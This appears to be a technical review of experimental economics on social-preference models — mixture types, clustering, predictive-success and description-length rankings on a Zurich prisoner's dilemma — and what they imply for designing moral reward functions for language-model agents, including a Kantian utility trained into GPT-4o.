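List's results show that parameters estimated from giving games apply less well to other games than they appear to, not that laboratory generosity is an artifact. In his treatment with earned money, 34 of 47 dictators took nothing from an anonymous stranger when they could have taken $5. List interprets the results as evidence of social preferences, though not of the kind in the standard models, and says that his treatments cannot identify the mechanism. The problem with the estimates can be seen in the Fehr–Schmidt model, where a dictator who gives anything must have a guilt weight of at least 0.5. In List's baseline, 71% of dictators gave something. People with weights above 0.5 should split equally even when they could take money. In the third treatment, however, only 10% gave anything, although at least half took less than the full $5,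 which also requires a weight of at least 0.5.

### Rewards based on final payoffs

A moral reward defined only on payoffs must give the same score to any two actions that leave everyone with the same amounts. Suppose a language-model agent manages money for a client. In one case, the agent's owner has $10, the client has nothing, and the agent gives the client $2. In another, the owner and client each have $5, and the agent moves $3 of the client's money to the owner. Both cases end with $8 for the owner and $2 for the client, so no choice of α and β can make the reward score the second action lower. If a designer wants the agent to distinguish them, the reward has to include who held the money beforehand or what the agent did. Some researchers already add penalties for breaking norms when they train language models.

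An agent that exactly maximized Krupka and Weber's formula would change its behavior between the giving game and the give-or-take game much more than people do. With their estimated weights, keeping all $10 in the giving game is worth 5.07 and splitting equally is worth 4.90, so the agent would keep everything. In the give-or-take game, the values are 4.89 and 5.01, so it would split equally.

The ratings also depend on which worse actions are available. People are less harsh on a dictator who gives nothing if the dictator could have taken money, and a formula meant to predict people needs to reproduce this. An agent rewarded by the same ratings would have more reason to keep everything whenever it could also steal, which few designers would want.

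## How people differ: models with a few preference types

A representative-agent model fits one set of weights to everyone, which hides the differences between people, while weights estimated separately for each person are noisy. A finite mixture model is a compromise that assumes the population consists of a few types, each with its own parameters. Estimating the model gives those parameters, each type's share of the population, and the probability that each person belongs to each type.

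### Estimating types and sorting people into them

Suppose there are K types. Type k has its own preference weights and choice noise, and makes up a share πₖ of the population. For a person of type k, the likelihood of their whole record of choices, fₖ, is the product of the logit probabilities of each choice. The researcher doesn't know the type, so the likelihood of person i's record is an average over the types, weighted by their shares:

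Lᵢ = π₁ × f₁ + π₂ × f₂ + … + π_K × f_K

The model multiplies the probabilities of a person's choices within each type before averaging across types, so it assumes that all of the person's choices come from the same type. Someone who repeatedly pays to make others poorer is therefore evidence for a separate type, whereas a representative-agent model treats the same behavior as noise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person belongs to type k is πₖ × fₖ / Lᵢ, where πₖ is the type's share of the population, fₖ is the probability of the person's choices given that type, and Lᵢ is the average of those probabilities across types, weighted by their shares.

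Sorting people into types requires knowing each type's parameters, which must themselves be estimated from the choices of the people in that type. The usual algorithm therefore starts with a guess at the parameters and computes each person's probability of belonging to each type. It then re-estimates each type's parameters from everyone's choices, weighting each person's choices by their probability of belonging to that type, and sets the type's share to the average of those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so researchers usually try several.

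*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) applied the method to students in Zurich and found strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic and envious types. The table uses the published estimates to show how quickly choices reveal a student's type when the student is ahead and can give up 100 points so that the other person gains 300.

| Type | Share | Chance of giving | Probability of type after one gift | After four gifts in five choices |
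|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | 82% | 75% | 98% |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | 18% | 19% | 1% |
| Envious | 12.1% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

Each student in Zurich made 117 choices per session, and nearly everyone's estimated probabilities of belonging to each type were close to 0 or 1. A probability near 1 means only that one type fits a person much better than the others do. That type may still fit poorly, or may not fit the same person a month later.

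### Three types of student

Two hundred students took part in February 2010, and 174 returned in May. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 whose choices reversed several times as the price of giving rose, leaving 160. In each session, the students played 39 dictator games with two options each. They faced the same choices again after a kind move by the other player, and again after an unkind one.

The utility function is Charness and Rabin's weighted sum with two reciprocity terms. The weight on the other player's payoff is

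w = ρ × ahead + σ × behind + γ × treated kindly + δ × treated unkindly

where each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The original paper writes β for ρ and α for σ. Its α is therefore a weight on a richer person's payoff, and has the opposite sign to the Fehr–Schmidt envy weight. Anyone who copies the published α into a Fehr–Schmidt reward without flipping the sign would turn altruists into envious people.

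In one of the kind moves, the other player gives up a split that pays the student 550 and the other player 530. The student can then take 1,050 and leave the other player 270, or take 690 and leave the other player 390. The student also makes this choice when the other player hasn't moved first, so any difference between the two choices measures reciprocity.

| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Envious |
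|---|---|---|---|
| Share, February / May | 40% / 36% | 47% / 54% | 12% / 10% |
| Weight when ahead (ρ) | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.13 / 0.10 | −0.15 / −0.05 |
| Weight when behind (σ) | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.06 | −0.44 / −0.33 |
| Change after kindness (γ) | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.17 / −0.03 |
| Change after unkindness (δ) | −0.05 / −0.08 | −0.03 / −0.02 | −0.08 / −0.02 |

For the envious type, only the weight when behind differs significantly from zero. With the February weights, a strong altruist who is ahead would pay 86 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar, and a moderate altruist would pay 15 cents. Bruhin and colleagues report that the envious type would pay 78 cents to lower a richer person's payoff by a dollar, but the correct figure is 0.437/1.437, or about 30 cents. Nunnari and Pozzi made the same error.

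The representative agent fitted to the same choices would pay about 33 cents to give a dollar when ahead, far from what either altruistic type would pay. When behind, it puts a small positive weight on the other person's payoff, so it would lower that payoff only by mistake, but up to a fifth of the students lowered it at some prices. A designer who used these average weights in a reward function would get an agent unlike any of the three types.

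Adding types always improves the fit, so fit alone cannot show how many there are. In February, the log-likelihood rose from −5,472 with one type to −4,921 with two, −4,202 with three and −4,039 with four. Bruhin and colleagues used a criterion that divides the ambiguity of the sorting by the improvement in fit over a single type, and three types scored best in both sessions. The three-type model was also more stable, since its shares and weights on payoffs did not change significantly between February and May, while the estimates with two or four types did.

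Individuals were less stable than the types. Almost every student belonged to one type with near certainty in each session, but only 76% kept the same type from February to May. Given the types' sizes, 41% would have done so by chance. Of the 19 students in the envious group in February, only 9 were still in it in May.

### Kindness compared with outcomes

Bruhin and colleagues conclude that outcomes matter more than reciprocity, which is clearly true for people who are ahead. The representative agent's weight of 0.26 rises to 0.33 after a kind act and falls to 0.22 after an unkind one. For people who are behind, the weight starts at 0.08, rises to 0.16 after kindness and falls to 0.04 after unkindness, so reciprocity matters about as much to them as the outcome does. Reciprocity was also less stable, with the effect of kindness falling from 0.07 in February to 0.03 in May.

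They also found that unkindness had no stronger effect than kindness, contrary to most earlier work. This may be because the unkind acts were mild. The students rated a sample of the moves from 1 (very unkind) to 5 (very kind). The kind moves averaged about 4.5, but the unkind ones averaged 2.5, only half a point below the middle of the scale. An insulting offer in an ultimatum game probably provokes the responder more than these moves did.

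Two other games in the May session support this suspicion. The students could pay 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower the other player's payoff by ten times as much. The estimated weights imply that neither kind of altruist would ever punish, because unkindness doesn't reduce their weight on the other player below zero. But both kinds punished players who had turned down an equal split of 600 each to take 900 and leave them 300. The envious students punished the most, as predicted. The model also predicts that they would punish after kind moves, but they did so significantly only after unkind ones.

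The students also played ten trust games as second movers. After the first mover had trusted them, they could keep 1,200 points and leave the first mover nothing, or give the first mover 900 at a cost to themselves of between 0 and 900. The May weights predict that a strong altruist will return trust at any cost up to about 880 points, that a moderate altruist will do so up to about 90, and that an envious student never will. Strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy. But moderate altruists often returned trust at low and medium costs, and envious students did so about as often.

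Bruhin and colleagues summarize the predictions by how much of the variation in behavior they explain.

| Predictors | Returning trust | Reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and background only | 6% | 4% |
| With predictions from the three types | 35% | 27% |
| With predictions from each person's own weights | 34% | 25% |

Three types did as well as 160 separate sets of weights, probably because pooling people averages out noise. The jump from 6% to 35% doesn't show how much the types themselves add. A student's personality is the same in all ten trust games, whereas the model's prediction changes with the cost of returning trust. Part of the improvement must therefore come from predicting that people return trust less often when it costs more. A representative agent could also predict this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

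### Three types of Swiss adult

*The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) uses data from 1,731 people who broadly represent French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 348 took part only in 2017, 916 only in 2020 and 467 in both years, which makes four data sets.

Each person chose among seven allocations on each of 12 lines, and the middle option was always an equal split. On some lines, a person could give up some of their own payoff to raise the other person's. On others, choosing the equal split instead of the option that paid them most lowered both payoffs.

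Instead of starting with a utility function, Fehr and colleagues sorted people by their raw choices. They turned each choice into a number from 0 (the option that pays the chooser least) to 1 (the one that pays most), so each person became a point with 12 coordinates. The algorithm, called DP-means, begins with one cluster centered on the average person. It goes through the people one by one and opens a new cluster whenever someone's squared distance from every existing center exceeds a threshold. Everyone else joins the nearest cluster. The algorithm then moves each center to the average of its members and repeats the process until nobody changes cluster. Each pass lowers the total

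sum of squared distances to cluster centers + threshold × number of clusters

The number of clusters can vary, but the researcher influences it by setting the threshold. Fehr and colleagues justify choosing three by comparing the average squared distance at different numbers of clusters. Adding a second cluster lowered it by 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the data set, adding a third lowered it by 0.12 to 0.24, and adding a fourth lowered it by at most 0.03. In three of the data sets, the fourth cluster contained one to nine people, and in the other it split an existing group in two. With two clusters, the algorithm merged selfish people with inequality-averse people in one data set and with altruists in another.

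| | Both years, in 2017 | Both years, in 2020 | 2017 only | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

The inequality-averse group mostly chose equal payoffs, whether this meant helping someone poorer or hurting someone richer. The altruists gave up some of their own payoff to help others but not to hurt them, and the selfish group mostly chose the option that paid them most.

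The same three types appear in every data set, and Fehr and colleagues call them strikingly stable over time. But among the 467 people who took part twice, the selfish group grew from 46 to 75. Individuals can also change type while the share of each type stays the same, as the Zurich students showed.

### The missing types

The two studies found different types. Among the students, there was no selfish type and no inequality-averse type, meaning people who dislike both being ahead and being behind. Among Swiss adults, the inequality-averse type was the largest, and up to a quarter of people were selfish.

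Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, gave the same 12 choices to 65 students from the two Zurich universities where Bruhin and colleagues had recruited. They compared the students with 815 Swiss adults, who appear to be the 2017 participants described above. Of the adults, 51% were inequality averse, 34% altruistic and 15% selfish. Of the students, 55% were selfish, 41% altruistic, and none belonged to an inequality-averse type.

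Studying students can therefore explain why Bruhin and colleagues found no inequality-averse type, but it makes the absence of a selfish one more puzzling. The price of giving probably explains that. A moderate altruist who is ahead would pay at most 15 cents to give someone a dollar. In the 12-choice task, the cheapest gift that costs the giver anything costs 20 cents per dollar, so a moderate altruist would choose like a selfish person on 11 of the 12 lines. On the remaining line, changing the other person's payoff is free. If that is right, the two student samples look much alike:

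| Bruhin and colleagues, 2010 | | Epper and colleagues, 2018 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 36–40% | Altruistic | 41% |
| Moderately altruistic | 47–54% | Selfish | 55% |
| Envious | 10–12% | Unclassified | 5% |

The average weights are similar too. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, a representative-agent model fitted to the 2010 students gives an envy weight of −0.08 and a guilt weight of 0.26. The regressions in Epper and colleagues imply averages of −0.20 and 0.26 for the later students.

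The estimation methods widen the apparent gap. A mixture model can detect a weight of 0.07 if people act on it consistently over many choices, while a clustering algorithm puts someone who gives slightly more than nothing close to someone who gives nothing. To check that their method doesn't find altruism where there is none, Bruhin and colleagues simulated a population in which people with no concern for others replaced the moderate altruists. The method recovered weights of almost exactly zero, so small weights are probably real. But when they allowed four types in the May data, a quarter of the students fell into one with weights of about 0.03. Those students would pay roughly 3 cents to give someone a dollar, and whether to call them selfish is a matter of labeling.

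The tasks also differ in whether they offer an equal split. Bruhin and colleagues never offered one. In an ultimatum experiment they cite, 71% of proposers chose 10 each over keeping 17 of 20. When the fairer option was 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33% chose it. Offering an equal split may well have increased the number of inequality-averse adults, but it can't be the whole explanation, since students with the same option hardly used it to lower someone else's payoff.

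Some adults, who answered online, may have clicked the middle option every time, and the algorithm would have classed them as inequality averse. But the adults also made choices on lines where the most equal option was at one end, and the three-type model predicted about 70% of those choices exactly. If everyone in the inequality-averse group had clicked the middle there too, the model could have predicted at most about 55%.

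Other samples also show the difference between students and adults. Epper and colleagues reanalyzed nine data sets collected with a different test of preferences. Between 7% and 12% of people were inequality averse in the five student samples, compared with 23% in a representative sample from Denmark, 42% in the United States, and 65% and 68% in two German surveys. The difference between Denmark and Germany suggests that "the general population" should not be treated as a single group.

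Age and education both seem to contribute. Among the Swiss adults, people 50 years older had envy weights about 0.75 higher and guilt weights about 0.7 higher. The study compared different people at a single date, so the pattern could reflect generations rather than aging. Among people aged 18 to 25, students had much lower weights than non-students. Income made no clear difference. The student sample was small, and the students came to a laboratory and earned less per point, though Epper and colleagues argue that being watched by experimenters should have made them less selfish.

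The choice of sample could change what an agent learns to do. An agent trained on the average weights of the Zurich students would never pay to make a richer person poorer. An agent trained on the average weights of the non-students aged 18 to 25 would, because their average envy weight was 0.43. It would also throw away its own money just to reduce its lead, because their average guilt weight was 1.04, above the limit Fehr and Schmidt set.

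### How new the predicted choices were

Fehr and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to choices on the 12 lines, allowing negative weights, and tested how well it predicted choices on other lines. Those other lines lay entirely on one side of equality or touched it only at an end. The table shows how often each model predicted the exact option out of seven. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

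| Data set | Representative agent | Three types | Individual weights | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, in 2017 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 33% |
| Both years, in 2020 | 49% | 67% | 68% | 29% |
| 2017 only | 64% | 72% | 70% | 29% |
| 2020 only | 51% | 67% | 68% | 28% |

The three-type model uses only six preference weights, while the individual model uses two per person. But applying the three-type model also requires knowing each person's type, which took 12 choices per person to find out. The individual model's estimation method pulls estimates for unusual people toward the average, which gives it some of the benefit of pooling and makes it less noisy than the kind Blanco and colleagues used.

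The model with types predicted choices better than the representative-agent model, by 7 or 8 percentage points in 2017 and by 15 to 18 points in 2020. The choice of test lines probably explains much of the larger gain in 2020. In 24 of the 50 lines that the paper lists for 2017, the option that pays the chooser most also leaves the smallest gap between the two payoffs, or ties for it, so selfish and inequality-averse people should choose alike. None of the eight lines used in 2020 has this property, because each runs from a nearly equal split of 700 and 800 to a more unequal one that pays the chooser more. The model with types predicted two thirds of those choices exactly, which is good evidence that the types differ in the way it describes.

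The machine-learning result is weaker evidence for economic theory than it looks. The algorithm, gradient boosting, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Fehr and colleagues gave it the end points of each line and a label for each person, and it reproduced 97% to nearly 100% of the choices it had trained on. Equality was always in the middle of those lines, so "this person picks the middle" was a perfect rule for an inequality-averse person, but it failed on the new lines. The utility function already contains the gap between the two payoffs, whereas the algorithm would have had to learn it from 12 lines. An algorithm given the gaps as inputs might have done much better.

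In all these predictions, the chooser divides money with a stranger who makes no move, and only the prices and the position of the equal option change. Most of the decisions that Blanco and colleagues tried to predict also depended on beliefs about other players. Everyone in their experiment faced identical payoffs, so it did not test how well their models predict responses to prices.

Types may therefore have predicted well mainly because the tests were easier, and partly because of pooling. In the Swiss data, individual weights predicted about as well as types did, so sorting people into types cannot explain the success. The Zurich trust games came closest to a harder test, but even there the second mover already knew what the first mover had done. The model still failed for the envious students, who returned trust when their weights implied they would exploit it. None of the three studies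 used types to predict a decision that depends on beliefs about what another player will do.

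## Ranking five models on one prisoner's dilemma data set

The first mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma has to guess how the second mover will respond, and researchers cannot derive that guess from a model of preferences. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) therefore asked 96 students in Zurich to estimate how often others would cooperate as second movers, and paid them more for accurate estimates. Each student also stated what they would do as first mover, and how they would respond to cooperation and to defection as second mover.

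Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection paid 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other player 5. Three letters describe a student's whole strategy. CCD, for example, means cooperating first, returning cooperation and answering defection with defection. About two thirds of the students chose one of just two of the eight possible strategies, with 33 choosing CCD and 32 choosing DDD.

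The students' beliefs were accurate on average. They expected 49% of second movers to return cooperation and 20% to cooperate after a defection, and the true rates were 47% and 16%. But those who matched the first mover's choice expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while those who always defected as second movers expected only 35%. This supports one explanation for the correlation between first and second moves in Blanco and colleagues' London experiment, that people expect others to behave as they do.

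### Five utility functions

Miettinen and colleagues compared six utility functions. The table leaves out the sixth, a reciprocity model, which in this game behaves almost identically to the last model in the table.

| Model | Utility | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | own payoff | none |
| Altruism | own + t × other's | 0 < t < 1 |
| Kantian | (1 − κ) × own + κ × what one would earn if both players used one's own strategy | 0 ≤ κ ≤ 1 |
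| Inequity aversion | Fehr–Schmidt formula | α ≥ β ≥ 0 |
| Conditional welfare | Charness and Rabin's weights, ρ when ahead and σ when behind | 0 ≤ σ ≤ ½, σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 |

The last two models are the same formula with different restrictions. Without the restrictions, each would account for 95% of the students, so comparing them tests whether people who are behind want to lower or raise the other player's payoff.

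The altruism model cannot produce the most common strategy, which is to return cooperation and answer defection with defection. An altruist who puts weight t on the other player's payoff values returning cooperation at 30 + 30t and exploiting it at 50 + 5t. Returning cooperation therefore requires t to be at least 0.8, but answering defection with defection requires t to be at most 0.125.

The Kantian model can account for players who cooperate first and also return cooperation. Exploiting a cooperator earns 20 points more against the actual opponent. But two players who both cooperate first and defect second earn 55 points between them, 5 fewer than if they had both cooperated. Someone who cooperates first will therefore also return cooperation if the Kantian weight κ satisfies 5κ ≥ 20(1 − κ), that is, if κ is at least 0.8.

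### Hits and permitted strategies

The simplest way to compare the models is by hit rate, the share of people whose strategy a model permits for some value of its weights. The trouble is that a formula flexible enough to permit all eight strategies would have a hit rate of 100% whatever the students did. Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker proposed a correction in 1983, now called predictive success:

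predictive success = hit rate − share of possible outcomes that the model permits

A model that permits everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so, on average, does one that picks its permitted outcomes at random.

The strategies a model permits depend on what first movers believe. In *Theory as data compression*, Carlos Cueva reanalyzed the Zurich data assuming that everyone knew the true cooperation rates of 47% and 16%.

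| Strategy | Students | Selfishness | Altruism | Kantian | Inequity aversion | Conditional welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | 33 | | | yes | | yes |
| DDD | 32 | | | | yes | |
| CDD | 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CCC | 7 | | yes | yes | | yes |
| DDC | 5 | | | | | |
| DCD | 3 | | | | yes | |
| DCC | 2 | | | | | |
| CDC | 1 | | yes | | | yes |
| Hit rate | | 14% | 22% | 55% | 50% | 56% |
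| Share permitted | | 13% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Predictive success | | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The Kantian model permits three of the eight strategies, and 53 of the 96 students chose one of them, so its score is 53/96 − 3/8 = 0.18. Conditional welfare has a slightly higher hit rate but ranks third because it permits a fourth strategy that only one student chose.

None of these scores is impressive, since permitting just the three most popular strategies would score 0.44. The Fehr–Schmidt formula with the average weights from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis permits only DDD. It scores 0.21, more than any model in the table, although it is wrong about two thirds of the students. Predictive success favors narrow predictions, so a model that permits few strategies can score well if just one of them is popular.

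### The original ranking

Miettinen and colleagues used each student's own stated beliefs, which raises the hit rates because students with the same weights can then make different first moves. In the first column below, students are grouped by the strategy they chose, and each of the eight groups has its own weights. In the columns marked "four groups", students who responded alike as second movers share the same weights. BIC combines a model's likelihood, computed here with choice noise, with a penalty for each parameter, and lower scores are better.

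| Model | Hit rate, eight groups | Predictive success, four groups | BIC, everyone pooled | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 | 393 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 398 | 323 |
| Kantian | 83% | 0.33 | 398 | 289 |
| Inequity aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 361 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 82% | 0.26 | 371 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 377 | 218 |

The Kantian model ties for first in one column, ranks first alone in another and ties for last in a third. It does badly when everyone shares one set of weights because the best-fitting κ is then zero, which makes it the selfish model with a penalty for an unused parameter. Inequity aversion ranks first in that comparison, and conditional welfare ranks first when each of the four groups has its own weights.

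These scores measure how compactly each formula describes the students' choices, and describing choices is easier than predicting them. Miettinen and colleagues formed the groups from the same choices they then used to test the models. They advise taking the results with "a big grain of salt", partly because each student played a single game once.

### Shorter descriptions of the same data

Penalizing a model for each parameter assumes that every parameter adds the same flexibility. In the Zurich game, the inequity aversion model has two weights but permits three strategies, the same number of strategies as the Kantian and altruism models each permit with one weight.

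Cueva shows with simulated lottery choices how badly this can mislead. One model had two parameters that both changed the curvature of the utility of money, so their effects largely overlapped. The other model had two parameters that changed the treatment of probabilities in separate ways, and it could fit many more patterns. When the first model had generated the data, BIC selected it only 48% of the time. Testing on held-out choices selected it 68% of the time, and a method that measures flexibility directly selected it 99% of the time.

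That method relies on the principle of minimum description length, which treats a model as a code for recording data. Recording one of eight equally likely strategies takes 3 bits. A good model assigns short codes to the strategies people actually choose, and saves space overall. The length for each student is

description length = −log₂(best likelihood of the observed strategy) + log₂(sum of the best likelihoods of all eight strategies)

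"Best" means with the weights that best suit that strategy. The first term measures fit and is zero when the fit is perfect. The second measures complexity and grows with the number of strategies the model could have fitted well. A model that fits all eight strategies perfectly has a complexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so it saves nothing.

In the deterministic version of the Kantian model, the three permitted strategies each have a best likelihood of 1, and Cueva assigns 1/8 to each of the other five. The model's complexity is therefore log₂(3 + 5/8) = 1.86 bits. It fails to predict the strategies of 45% of the students, and encoding each of these takes 3 bits, which adds an average of 1.34 bits per student. The total is 3.20 bits, more than the 3 bits per student needed to list the strategies without a model.

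| Model | Preference weights | Complexity, with noise | Bits per student, deterministic | Bits per student, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | 1 | 1.95 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 2.30 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 1.93 | 3.36 | 3.12 |
| Selfishness | 0 | 1.17 | 3.50 | 3.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 1.98 | 4.20 | 3.73 |

None of the five models compresses the data in its deterministic form. With choice noise added, the Kantian model compresses the data by 11% and the conditional welfare model by a negligible 0.2%, while the other three still don't compress it.

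Most of the improvement from adding noise comes from the 32 students who always defected (DDD). Under Cueva's assumption about beliefs, a selfish first mover expects 16.75 points from cooperating and 16.4 from defecting. These are so close that a little noise makes the selfish person defect almost half the time. The best likelihood of DDD in the Kantian model, which includes selfishness as a special case, therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.41. Without this increase, the noisy Kantian model would also need more than 3 bits.

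A margin of a third of a point is easily reversed. If first movers held the students' average stated beliefs, 49% and 20%, a selfish person would expect 17.25 from cooperating and 18 from defecting, and would choose DDD. The Kantian model would then permit five strategies, covering 90 of the 96 students. Its predictive success would rise to 0.31, and even its deterministic version would need only 2.61 bits. It would remain in first place. On predictive success, conditional welfare would move up to second and inequity aversion would fall from second to fourth. The finding that only noisy versions compress the data therefore depends on assuming that students knew the true rates, but their average estimates were 2 and 4 points higher.

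All five models also do worse than a table of how many students chose each strategy. A code based on those frequencies would need about 2.5 bits per student, including a penalty for flexibility. The comparison is a little unfair, because the penalty applies once to the whole table but once per student to the models, which allow each student different weights. A finite mixture model with a few Kantian types might do better. The table also can't predict what the students would do if the payoffs changed, and such predictions are the main reason for wanting a utility function.

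### Completeness and restrictiveness

Many experiments have too many possible outcomes to list. In a dictator game with finely divisible money, a formula that predicts an exact gift at each price permits a vanishingly small share of the possible patterns. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that Selten's measure then rates every such formula as maximally restrictive, however many patterns it can approximate.

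Two other measures use distances instead of counting hits. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, introduced the measure of completeness that Liang describes, the share of predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

When many people have faced each choice, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error without machine learning, by tabulating the best prediction for each choice. Prospect theory was 95% complete for the values people put on simple lotteries, while the best model tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. A nearly complete model can still predict individual choices poorly if the available information doesn't allow better predictions.

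Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, supplied the other half, the test of flexibility on random patterns, and called its score restrictiveness:

restrictiveness = average distance from random patterns to the model's best fit / average distance from the same patterns to the baseline

The two measures rank one model above another only when it does better on both. When the more complete model is also the more flexible one, description length still ranks them, because it puts fit and complexity in the same units.

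Armouti-Hansen's *Essays on The Behavioral Foundations of Choice* (2021) measured the completeness of social preference models on the Zurich choices from which Bruhin and colleagues estimated their three types. A model's completeness was its improvement in prediction over assuming selfishness, as a share of the improvement machine learning achieved. A representative-agent model, which gives everyone the same weights, was about 82% complete when it had separate weights for being ahead, being behind, and kind and unkind treatment. More elaborate formulas could therefore improve on it only a little if they also gave everyone the same weights.

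With three types, completeness was 85% to 88%. The gain was small partly because the benchmark algorithm could now use each subject's identity, which made it harder to match. Armouti-Hansen treats these figures as upper bounds, since a better algorithm might predict choices more accurately. Linear formulas were 88% to 93% complete for one large type of subject but only 60% to 65% for the other, whose choices seem to follow some pattern that the formulas miss.

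In other areas, machine learning has helped to identify such patterns. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg examined games in which an algorithm predicted people's first moves correctly and the leading economic model did not. The players in those games acted as if they were averse to risk. Once the economic model allowed for this, it predicted as well as the algorithm. Economic models are already nearly complete for average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but they fall well short of algorithms in predicting how people first play an unfamiliar game.

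Andrews and colleagues found that economic models of lottery choice had an advantage in new settings. Liang cites a policy study with a similar result, in which economic models gave better recommendations about cash transfers in new places than black-box methods did. Neither result concerns weights on other people's payoffs.

Einsiedler's test takes a model's parameters from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the data at hand, which is closer to what a designer does when copying published weights. In this test, which also used lotteries, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility, the standard model of choice under risk, kept 85%, but disappointment aversion kept only 3%. A formula can therefore fit well and still have almost no predictive value with parameters taken from elsewhere, so a designer would want the same test for the Fehr–Schmidt weights before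 relying on them.

### Using the ranking to choose a reward

The most dependable result in the Zurich data is that the altruism model comes last, or ties for last, on predictive success and BIC in every comparison above. It does so because a fixed weight on the other player's payoff cannot produce conditional cooperation. An agent meant to treat cooperators and defectors as most people do therefore needs more than a fixed weight.

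The experiment cannot show whether the weight on the other player's payoff should depend on who is ahead or on how the other player behaved. A second mover never finishes ahead of a defector or behind a cooperator, so the two kinds of weight fit almost equally well. Agents trained on them would act alike in this game, but could act very differently towards someone who had cheated them and was still poorer than they were.

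A designer who adopted the top-ranked formula would also still have to make the main decision, which is what value to give κ. A Kantian agent cooperates first whether κ is 0.9 or 0.5, but it returns the other player's cooperation at 0.9 and exploits it at 0.5. Both patterns count as successes in the ranking, since 33 students followed the first and 13 followed the second.

One of the rewards that Tennant and colleagues tried was the sum of both players' points. It would describe these students very poorly, because it implies cooperating in every situation, which only seven of them chose. Two agents trained on it would earn 60 points between them, the most the game allows, but either would get 5 points against someone who always defects. Whether it is a good reward depends on whom the agent will meet and what its designer wants for them, and neither can be determined from how well the reward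 fits the students' choices.

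## A Kantian utility function estimated on people and trained into GPT-4o

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to act on the Kantian formula. They set κ, the weight on what one would earn if everyone acted the same way, to 0.5. They took the formula, the test games and the human benchmark from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment in Tilburg.

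### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced the formula in 2013 and called people who follow it *homo moralis*. Such a person is selfish at κ = 0, while at κ = 1 they pick whichever strategy would earn them the most if the opponent used it too, whether or not they believe the opponent will do so.

The formula comes from a model of evolution. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarizes the result, evolution leads to κ = 0 when people meet at random but can favor a positive κ when they tend to meet others like themselves.

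For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) treats κ as the probability that each other person independently switches to one's own strategy. In a group of four where each unit contributed to a common pot pays every member 0.4, a contributor loses 0.6 per unit and gains 0.4 for each of the other three who hypothetically follows. The expected gain is 1.2κ, so contributing is worthwhile when 1.2κ ≥ 0.6, or κ ≥ 0.5.

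### Eighteen games with stated beliefs

Van Leeuwen and Alger added the Kantian term to the Fehr–Schmidt terms for envy and guilt:

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other used one's own strategy − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

Dictator games can't separate κ from ordinary altruism, because either motive can explain any gift. Suppose the experimenter multiplies each gift by m. An altruist who puts weight w on the recipient's payoff gives when wm exceeds 1 − w. A Kantian imagines being the recipient of the same gift, and gives when κm exceeds 1.

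In games with two movers, researchers can distinguish the motives if they know what each person expects. Someone who expects nobody to return trust has no reason to invest if they are selfish or dislike being behind. A Kantian with the same expectation who would return trust may invest anyway, because the partner they imagine also returns it.

Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore used six versions of each of three games: a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game with two choices per player, and an ultimatum game with one equal and one unequal offer. Subjects chose what to do in both roles before learning which one they would play. They also guessed what percentage of the others would make each choice, and earned more for accurate guesses.

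Lu and colleagues reprint the pooled estimates as α = 0.16, β = 0.24, κ = 0.10 and λ = 7.19. They report 112 subjects, but the choice frequencies they print match those of all 136 participants in the 2021 draft.

The standard error of 0.02 understates the uncertainty in the guilt weight. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) reports that van Leeuwen and Alger's pooled estimates have a positive α and κ but a β of zero. The results probably disagree because they rest on different assumptions about attitudes to risk. The main estimates in the 2021 draft assume that each extra point is worth less than the one before, whereas a λ as large as 7.19 makes sense only if utility is measured in points. If this explains the disagreement, the same choices imply a guilt weight of either 0.24 or zero, depending on the assumption.

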